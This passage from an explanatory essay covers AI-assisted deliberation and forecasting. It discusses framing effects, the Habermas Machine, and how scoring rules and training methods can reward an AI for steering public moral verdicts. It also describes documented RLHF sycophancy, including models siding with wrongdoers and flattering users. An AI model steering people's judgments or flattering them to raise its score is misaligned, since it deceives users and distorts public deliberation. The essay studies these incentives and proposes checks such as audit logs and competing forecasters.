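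The order of cases may influence which general principles people endorse as well as how they judge single cases, although the evidence for principles is weaker. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of cases substantially changed which moral principles philosophers later endorsed. In their 2015 study, they did not reproduce this effect for the principle they had expected to shift, that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect.

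The disease problem is famous because its effect is so large. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative wordings of the same moral choice. The average difference between groups was 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger effects reduced it to 0.22, which is roughly the difference between 40% and 50% approval on a yes-or-no question.

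If half of all descriptions of the drug were negative and got 40% approval, and half were positive and got 50%, the standard deviation would be five points, as in the example of the 20 wordings. But the best description would reach only 50%. To reach 54%, the AI would have to find wordings that win more approval than the standard positive ones. This may be possible, because psychologists wrote the standard ones to test a theory, not to maximize approval.

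*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) is more reassuring. Demaree-Cotton collected studies that varied the order or wording of moral questions, and compared the share of people who gave a certain answer under each version. If 88% gave it under one version and 66% under the other, she counted 22% of judgments as depending on the version and 78% as stable. On average, 80% were stable. She also argued that these studies probably exaggerate the effect of framing, because they use strange dilemmas that few people have strong views about.

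McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not show how likely a particular person is to change their answer. Switches in opposite directions cancel out, so the 80% is better read as an upper limit on stability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore showed the same people more than one version in *Moral framing effects within subjects*.

Even if the 80% figure is right, wording could still change the result for the grief drug. The public starts only five points short of a majority, so changing 5% of people's verdicts could be enough. Most people also have weak views about strange cases like this one.

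The choice of alternatives can also matter when nobody votes in rounds. Lecture notes titled *Are Philosophers Subject To Framing Effects When Considering Ethical Scenarios?* describe a 2020 experiment by Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer in which philosophers were more willing to endorse killing one person to save nine when they had five alternatives than when they had six. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that people's moral judgments can fully reverse depending on the task they use to express them. It supports the view that people sometimes construct such judgments on the spot, as most people would have to for the drug.

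### A machine that drafts what people will endorse

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses much the same method as the AI with 20 descriptions, for the more respectable purpose of helping people to agree. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British residents, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works as follows:

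1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the most successful drafts, which people then rank themselves.
5. People criticize the winning statement, and the system produces revised versions in the same way.

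To compare the machine with humans, Tessler and colleagues gave one person in each of 75 groups some training as a mediator and a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals. The machine also wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers adjusted for length.

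Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, say the machine might consider, for example, 32 drafts, and report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to people's high endorsement. Choosing drafts by predicted approval can therefore win real people's endorsement, at least when the predictor has learned from thousands of their earlier rankings.

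People's own views also changed. After the discussions, the margin between a group's larger and smaller sides grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had written themselves. In a representative sample of 200 people, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%.

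Tessler and colleagues tested whether the AI had pushed people in a particular direction. Groups that saw more statements leaning one way were not significantly more likely to move that way. The AI's first statements also gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, equal to their share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 36%. This is fairly good evidence against a political slant, but weaker evidence against an effect of phrasing, because a statement midway between two opinions can still persuade people through its wording. But groups seemed to converge about as much when they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than anything special about the AI's language.

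Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine is required to produce agreement, so a discussion can't end with people discovering that their positions are irreconcilable. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, writing that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a "settled disagreement" without agreeing with everything in it.

Palomo Hernández's complaint about the agenda is harder to answer. He cites the political scientist Robert Dahl's requirement that the members of a democratic association control what goes on its agenda. A language model generated the questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. One example asked whether to "further" increase corporate taxes, and "further" can suggest that these taxes have already gone up a lot.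 Palomo Hernández concedes that groups could use the machine on questions they chose themselves.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement an AI can generate and worries about people's autonomy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from these criticisms that high endorsement isn't enough, and that participants must also be able to trace how a statement used their contribution and to contest it.

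In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original system avoided proposing the same draft twice but did not ensure a representative range of drafts. They suggest showing people the predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes. They also warn that using a machine to seek the endorsement of thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. For 1,000 residents, they propose finding agreement first at 100 tables of ten, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters.

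Whoever assigns the seats would then have a kind of agenda control. If each table, each cluster and the final round followed a majority of six out of ten, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 well-placed residents could decide the matter for all 1,000. Random seating would make such a placement very unlikely.

A newer system, *Habermolt* (2026), has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning for each round takes up participants' time. But the less people read and rank for themselves, the fewer chances there are to compare predicted endorsement with actual endorsement. The public may also not want AI involved in deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to take part in deliberation if an AI facilitated it, although they judged the idea without seeing any AI's work.

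### A rule designed to win votes

An earlier DeepMind project used predicted approval to design the option itself. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had groups of four play an investment game for money. In each round, players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. One player always received ten coins, while the other three each received between two and ten, depending on the group.

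The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. A second AI then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, new human players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule for ten rounds each and voted on which to play again.

| Rival rule | Vote for the AI's rule |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back their own contribution plus its growth | 60.8% |
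| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players contributed | 54.5% |
| A trained human decides each round | 63.3% |

The AI's rule also rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, which helped poorer players, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Koster and colleagues could work this out because the rule had no memory and they could draw it as a simple chart. The rule's narrowest win was against the most similar rival, and it had no reliable lead over that rival in the most unequal groups.

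Winning these pairwise votes doesn't show that the AI's rule would beat every possible rule, as the votes on the grief drug illustrate. Koster and colleagues did look for a strong rival, though, by running a tournament among a large family of rules with the simulated players. The winner later came closest to beating the AI's rule when real people voted.

The researchers acknowledge that an AI which maximizes votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. This worried them less than it would elsewhere because the poorer players were the majority in their game. They describe the method as a way to research policies and explicitly reject "AI government". Four of them went on to work on the Habermas Machine, which applied predicted approval to political argument instead of a game with payoffs.

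### Where values end and weaknesses begin

Democratic AI fits the first half of the tempting view that changing the option respects people's values while changing the words exploits their weaknesses. Its players knew the rules only as A and B and experienced both before voting, so a clever description could not have won their votes. The AI also did better by learning from real behaviour. Its rule got 57.2% of the vote against one designed for perfectly rational players. That other rule gave the richest player so little that this player soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost out.

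But a change in wording can help people judge well, for example by correcting the mistaken belief that the drug erases memories, and a change to the option can exploit people. The AI might slow the drug so that it works over three months because people value time to mourn, or because they hardly notice a gradual change. The redesigned drug is the same in both cases, but people who value time to mourn should still prefer it after hearing exactly how they will feel at the end of the three months.

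To test wording, researchers could check whether a phrase raises approval of a worse option just as much. Suppose that calling the drug "a treatment for prolonged distress" raises approval by nine points. Another panel could read the same phrase in a description of a drug that also dulls users' affection for the living. If the phrase adds nine points there too, its effect doesn't depend on what is good about the original drug. The sentence about memories, by contrast, couldn't truthfully describe a drug that erased them.

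A one-sided description can pass this test, for example by mentioning the children whose parents can look after them again but not the neglected graves. So researchers should also show people the descriptions that the AI rejected, explain that it expected these descriptions to get less approval, and ask whether they stand by their verdict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that asking people to imagine other descriptions would not be enough. People's first answers can anchor their later ones, so half of the panel should start with a rejected description.

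There are still cases that no test will settle. Someone who knows both facts throughout may approve of the drug when they think about the children and disapprove when they think about the grave. The AI would then be choosing which of the person's two real values to bring to mind.

### Checks on the wording and the agenda

The simplest check is to have several people write descriptions without seeing any forecasts, then average the forecasts those descriptions produce. With the numbers used above, the average from five descriptions would usually fall within four or five points of 45%. The company must commit to publishing all of them. Otherwise, it could commission 20 and report the five most favorable. The writers also need to have different views of the drug, since five people who all like it may all describe it in terms of relief. The check could vary the question as well as the description.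 O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked different people whether the same acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy".

Opponents of the drug could also write a description. If they choose the best of 20 for their purposes and forecast as well as the company, their version gets about 36%, and the average of the two is back at 45%. But if their forecasts correlate only weakly (0.3) with the real results, their version gets 42%, and the average is 48%. To cancel the company's advantage, opponents therefore need access to the same forecaster.

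They should be able to add options as well, because rewording the existing ones won't reveal that the AI left prescriptions off the list. People could abuse this, since an extra option can change how others judge the rest. The Habermas Machine's voting rule prevents one version of this problem, in which near-identical drafts split the vote. For the three options on the drug, the public could vote on every pair at once. The result would show that each option loses to another, which is more accurate than declaring a winner that depends on the order of the votes.

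A stricter rule would accept a verdict only if it stays the same when the option is reworded. Suppose the drug needs a majority under each of five randomly chosen descriptions, with a fresh panel for each. If we ignore sampling error, a drug with 45% average support has a 16% chance of getting a majority under one description, but only about a one-in-10,000 chance under all five. A drug with 60% average support has an 89% chance of passing all five.

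An option with a narrow majority of 52% average support would pass only 12% of the time, so the rule strongly favours leaving things as they are. It would be fairer to require rejections to hold up under rewording too, and to call any other result undecided. The descriptions must also stay secret until the AI has submitted its option. Otherwise it could design the drug to suit those five descriptions, just as it could choose one description out of 20.

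Developers could also make the AI keep a record of every description and option it considered, along with its forecast for each. Suppose an auditor finds 20 descriptions with an average forecast of 45%, and sees that the company used one with a forecast of 54%. The auditor can then measure the effect of the selection without surveying anybody. The Habermas Machine already generates this kind of record whenever it ranks its drafts.

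## Whether training a forecaster rewards it for moving the verdict

An auditor can use a log to see which forecasts and descriptions an AI considered, but not why it learned to prefer some of them. That depends partly on what its developers rewarded. They might reward *accuracy*, by grading forecasts against what people later say, or *approval*, by favouring answers and options that people like. Either kind of reward can give an AI a reason to change people's verdicts.

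The two rewards can even lead the AI to move approval in opposite directions. In the bandwagon public, announcing p leads to approval of R(p) = 0.25 + 0.4p. If the developers reward approval of the grief drug, the AI does best by announcing 100%, which raises approval to 65%. If they reward accuracy with the Brier score, the AI does best by announcing 25%, as we saw earlier, which lowers approval to 35%.

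### Why a false forecast can get the best score

Suppose that after the announcement the developers ask one randomly drawn person whether the drug is acceptable, and grade the forecast with the Brier score. The person approves with probability R(p), so the expected score is:

R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = 0.2p² − 0.1p + 0.25

The expected score is lowest, and so best, at p = 0.25. Announcing 25% instead of the self-consistent 41.7% adds 0.01 to the score for the forecast's error. But it also moves opinion further from an even split, which makes one person's answer easier to guess and lowers the score by about 0.016.

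An AI that announces the self-consistent figure can still improve its score by moving away from it. If it announces one point less, approval falls by 0.4 points, so the forecast is 0.6 points out. The formula squares that error, so it adds only 0.00004 to the score, while the more lopsided split between approval and disapproval takes off 0.0007. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, for smooth scoring rules, if we draw a response function at random from a broad range of smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except perhaps at 0% or 100%.

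How much this matters depends on the slope of the response, a. In the table, as before, the baseline is 45% and the public thinks opinion is evenly split. The self-consistent forecast is then 5/(1 − a) points below 50%, and the best-scoring one is 5/(1 − 2a) points below. The first three slopes come from Rothschild and Malhotra's poll experiment.

| Slope | Self-consistent forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Approval after announcing the best-scoring forecast |
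| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135 | 44.2% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| 0.225 | 43.5% | 40.9% | 43.0% |
| 0.314 | 42.7% | 36.6% | 40.8% |
| 0.4 | 41.7% | 25% | 35% |
| 0.45 | 40.9% | 0% | 22.5% |

At the gentlest slope, the AI gains by distorting its forecast by one point. At a slope of 0.45, it does best by forecasting that nobody accepts the drug.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, for a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most the steepest slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. The bandwagon forecast's error equals this limit, since 0.4 × 25 = 10 points. Because no forecast can be more than 50 points from 50%, a slope of 0.135 limits the error to 6.75 points.

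Questions with more possible answers have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random response functions for questions with five answers. The average error was about as large as overstating one answer's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. The functions were invented, so the result is little evidence of how strongly real people respond to forecasts.

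*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case where the best-scoring forecast leads to avoidable deaths. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without this care and 20% with it. No forecast can be accurate, because a prediction above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other prediction leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, at which these patients don't get the extra care and 90% of them die. Its expected Brier score is 0.13 (lower is better), while any forecast that triggers the care has an expected score above 0.41.

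### Changing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no questions, developers can make the error as small as they like by choosing another proper scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use one whose penalty for misreporting grows exponentially with the announced figure, which keeps the penalty large compared with what the AI can gain by moving people. If developers tune the rule to allow an error of one percentage point at a slope of 0.4, the highest-scoring forecast for the bandwagon public is 43.3%, and 42.3% of people then approve.

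The disadvantage is that this version of the rule penalizes misstating a true figure of 67% nearly 800 times as heavily as misstating a true 50% by the same amount. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight limit has a similar imbalance, and they warn that an AI might learn to forecast badly wherever the penalty is small.

The exponential rule also favours some forecasts over others when several would come true. For the public that responds steeply, the Brier score rates forecasts of 11% and 89% equally, but the exponential rule gives 89% the better score, and its mirror image would favour 11%. Developers who adopted the exponential rule only to make their AI more accurate would therefore also be choosing the verdict.

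With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain level, which depends on how strongly people respond to the forecast. Adding "unsure" to the survey would be enough to create this limit. In the bandwagon case, Boeken and colleagues' correction for how divided people are avoids the limit by grading the forecast against many answers instead of one.

### Training that treats people's answers as fixed

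The training method also affects what an AI learns. Most methods adjust a model using a *gradient*, which measures how the score would change if the forecast changed slightly. A *stop-gradient* treats part of that calculation as fixed. Here it treats people's answers as fixed, as if they would be the same whatever the AI announced.

For the bandwagon public, the full gradient is 0.4p − 0.1, which is zero at a forecast of 25%. With a stop-gradient it becomes 2(p − R(p)) = 1.2p − 0.5, which is zero at 41.7%. If the AI announces 30%, training on the full gradient lowers the forecast, while training with the stop-gradient raises it.

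The simplest kind of training has the stop-gradient built in. The AI announces a figure, somebody answers the survey, and the training moves the forecast a little towards that answer. The update ignores how the person would have answered after a different announcement. Treutlein and Hudson show that such training can settle on a self-consistent forecast but gives the AI no reason to prefer one such forecast over another.

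This protection is easy to lose. Many reinforcement learning systems use *policy gradients*, where the AI tries different forecasts and training makes those that scored well more likely. A forecast of 25% scores better on average than one of 41.7%, so training favours 25%. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a search over training settings can have the same effect if developers keep whichever settings produce the best total score.

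| What the developers do | Forecast that the training favours |
| --- | --- |
| Grade only forecasts that nobody has heard | 45% |
| Publish forecasts and move each one towards the answers | 41.7% |
| Publish forecasts and reinforce those that score well | 25% |
| Publish forecasts from several versions and keep the best scorer | 25% |
| Reinforce forecasts that lead to high approval | 100% |

The public and its baseline are the same in every row, and the first four rows use the same scoring rule, so a company could move from one row to another without changing its stated goal of accuracy. Bengio and colleagues' consequence-invariant training is meant to rule out the methods that lead to 25% or 100%.

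### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to have two forecasters compete, each rewarded with its own score minus the other's. If one makes people easier to predict, both scores improve by the same amount, so neither forecaster's reward changes.

Hudson designed this for forecasts that guide a choice, such as the earlier choice between drug A, which 50% would accept, and drug B, which 25% would. A single AI gained by reporting only 20% for A, which led the company to build B. Suppose two competing forecasters both tell this lie, and the company believes the more favourable forecast for each drug. If one of them switches to the true 50%, the company builds A. The honest forecaster then has an expected score of 0.25 and the other has 0.34. Lower is better, so the honest forecaster wins by 0.09. Exaggerating a drug's acceptance doesn't work either, because a rival who reports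 the true figure for that drug will score better.

Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, none can gain by being the only one to lie, and the company ends up with the option it would choose if it knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all forecasters, options and outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this. Hudson also shows how to search many options with few comparisons, by repeatedly splitting them in half and asking which half to keep. An AI that had invented 1,000 options could find the best one in ten rounds.

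These proofs don't cover cases where only one figure is announced, but the subtraction can help there too. Say the company publishes the average of two forecasts to the bandwagon public. If one forecaster gives 41.7% and the other gives 25%, the average is 33.3% and approval settles at 38.3%. The forecaster that gave 25% is off by 13.3 points and its rival by only 3.3, so the attempt to steer approval fails.

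With the steep public, however, competition can reward sabotage. If one forecaster gives 11%, the other can win by giving 100%, which makes the average forecast about 56% and approval about 59%. Both forecasts are then very inaccurate, but the forecast of 100% is off by 41 points and the forecast of 11% by 48.

Hudson tested the method for guiding choices in a toy environment with eight options and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities. He deliberately trained the model with a gradient that included the forecast's effect on the decision. Without competition, the model became very accurate about whichever option the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all the options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. When the model competed with a copy of itself, its accuracy improved both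 for the chosen option and across all the options, and the decision-maker did better.

In a second experiment, Hudson began with a model that had already learned to steer. Removing the reward for steering made the model steer less. Making it produce two slightly different forecasts and compete with itself reduced the steering further and faster.

### Incentives that ordinary training hides

Researchers had already worried that a small change in training could bring out such behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they will later receive. One example is a news recommender that improves its accuracy by driving away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict.

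They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *hidden* if no amount of training would lead the system to the behaviour, and *revealed* if training would. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

In one of their tests, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less in the next round, so the system can improve its later score by accepting a worse one now. Systems almost never learned to do this under ordinary training, but they often did under *population-based training*, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This favours copies that have made their own later predictions easier.

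This behavior can also arise without such a selection step. In another test, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and set it to consider only immediate rewards. In three of five runs, it still learned to take an action whose reward came only in the following round.

They also simulated a news service whose readers grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made them change the readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a weak system can pass a test that a stronger one would fail. The researchers programmed the readers to be influenced, so this is evidence about training methods and not about real audiences.

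Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the systems between copies of the environment, so that a system that changed its readers would not benefit from the change. Rotation worked well in the simple tests but poorly in the news simulation. Rotation also wouldn't help with the bandwagon public, because an announcement there changes the answers that the developers use to grade it.

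### What human ratings reward

Rewards for approval are already common. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Bengio and colleagues point out that this rewards the language model for its answers' effects on the people who judge them.

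One result is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Training can amplify a mild preference among raters for such answers. Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false claim half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. In the standard mathematical model of this training, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, where β measures how strongly the developers optimize for reward. The language model then agrees 60% of the time if β = 1 and 88% of the time if β = 5.

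Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training increases agreement with the user exactly when agreeing answers earn more than corrections on an average that gives extra weight to the highest rewards. They also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the rewards favoured agreeing with the user. Choosing the highest-reward answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so human feedback can also reward correction.

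Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing the model slightly whenever it agrees with a false claim. This would be hard to apply to the grief drug, because developers would first have to decide which moral verdicts are false.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) present evidence that flattery changes moral judgments. They gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all these writers to be in the wrong, but the models on average took the writer's side 51% of the time.

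In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either validated or challenged them. Those it validated rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the AI's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, people's judgments did not depend on whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

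None of the experiments had a neutral group, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues also didn't train any models on ratings, so they only infer that such training has probably made models more flattering. Shapira and colleagues' results fit that inference.

People seem to reward this behaviour outside experiments too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. In some, the AI called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user valued. Severe cases of any kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion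 received more approval than average. The researchers mostly measured this potential because they usually couldn't see whether anyone's values had changed.

Most of this evidence is about people's own lives, and the AI mainly reinforced what they already wanted to believe. An AI that did the same with forecasts might tell an enthusiast that most people accept the grief drug and tell the widow that most people reject it. Both might like what they heard, but at least one forecast would be false. If each then held their view more firmly, the AI could also predict more easily what they would say.

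### When a reward becomes a habit

An AI won't necessarily learn to steer people, even if its training would reward steering. At a slope of 0.135, announcing the best-scoring 43.2% instead of the self-consistent 44.2% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. To detect that difference reliably by trial and error, a company would need about nine million individual answers for each of the two forecasts. At a slope of 0.4, it would need about 16,000 for each. An AI could need far fewer if it noticed the same pattern across many products, or already knew that people tend to follow a majority.

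An AI might also steer people even though its training never rewarded it for doing so. If developers train it only on old questions, whose answers its forecasts can't affect, it might still learn to choose whichever forecast will score best, and nobody could tell until its forecasts started to influence people. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls a forecaster *consequence-blind* if it ignores its own influence, and concludes that nobody knows how to make training more likely to produce one. So Sharadin reasonably demands that developers show that a predictor has no incentive to shape preferences, but meeting that demand would not be enough.

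We also can't identify the reward from the forecasts alone. Suppose the developers of the grief drug's AI reward it for accuracy and also for approval, with a weight of w on approval. The AI then earns the highest reward by announcing 0.25 + w to the bandwagon public. If w is one sixth, this is 41.7%, which is self-consistent. The AI would appear honest because its two incentives to mislead people cancelled out.

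No published study seems to have shown an AI moving people's moral verdicts to improve its own forecasts. The proofs show that some scoring rules would reward an AI for doing this, and models learned to exploit such rewards in experiments that used toy environments. The studies of deployed chatbots found flattery, which doesn't require the AI to forecast anything.

For a direct test, researchers could train two copies of the same forecaster with the same policy-gradient method, one on published forecasts and the other on unpublished ones. They would then publish forecasts from both copies and survey the audiences, along with a group that heard neither. Under the Brier score, a forecaster that steers people tends to announce figures further from 50% than the approval that follows. For example, it might announce 25% approval before 35% approve. Ordinary overconfidence produces the same pattern,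 so researchers would need to check whether the copy trained on published forecasts showed it more strongly.
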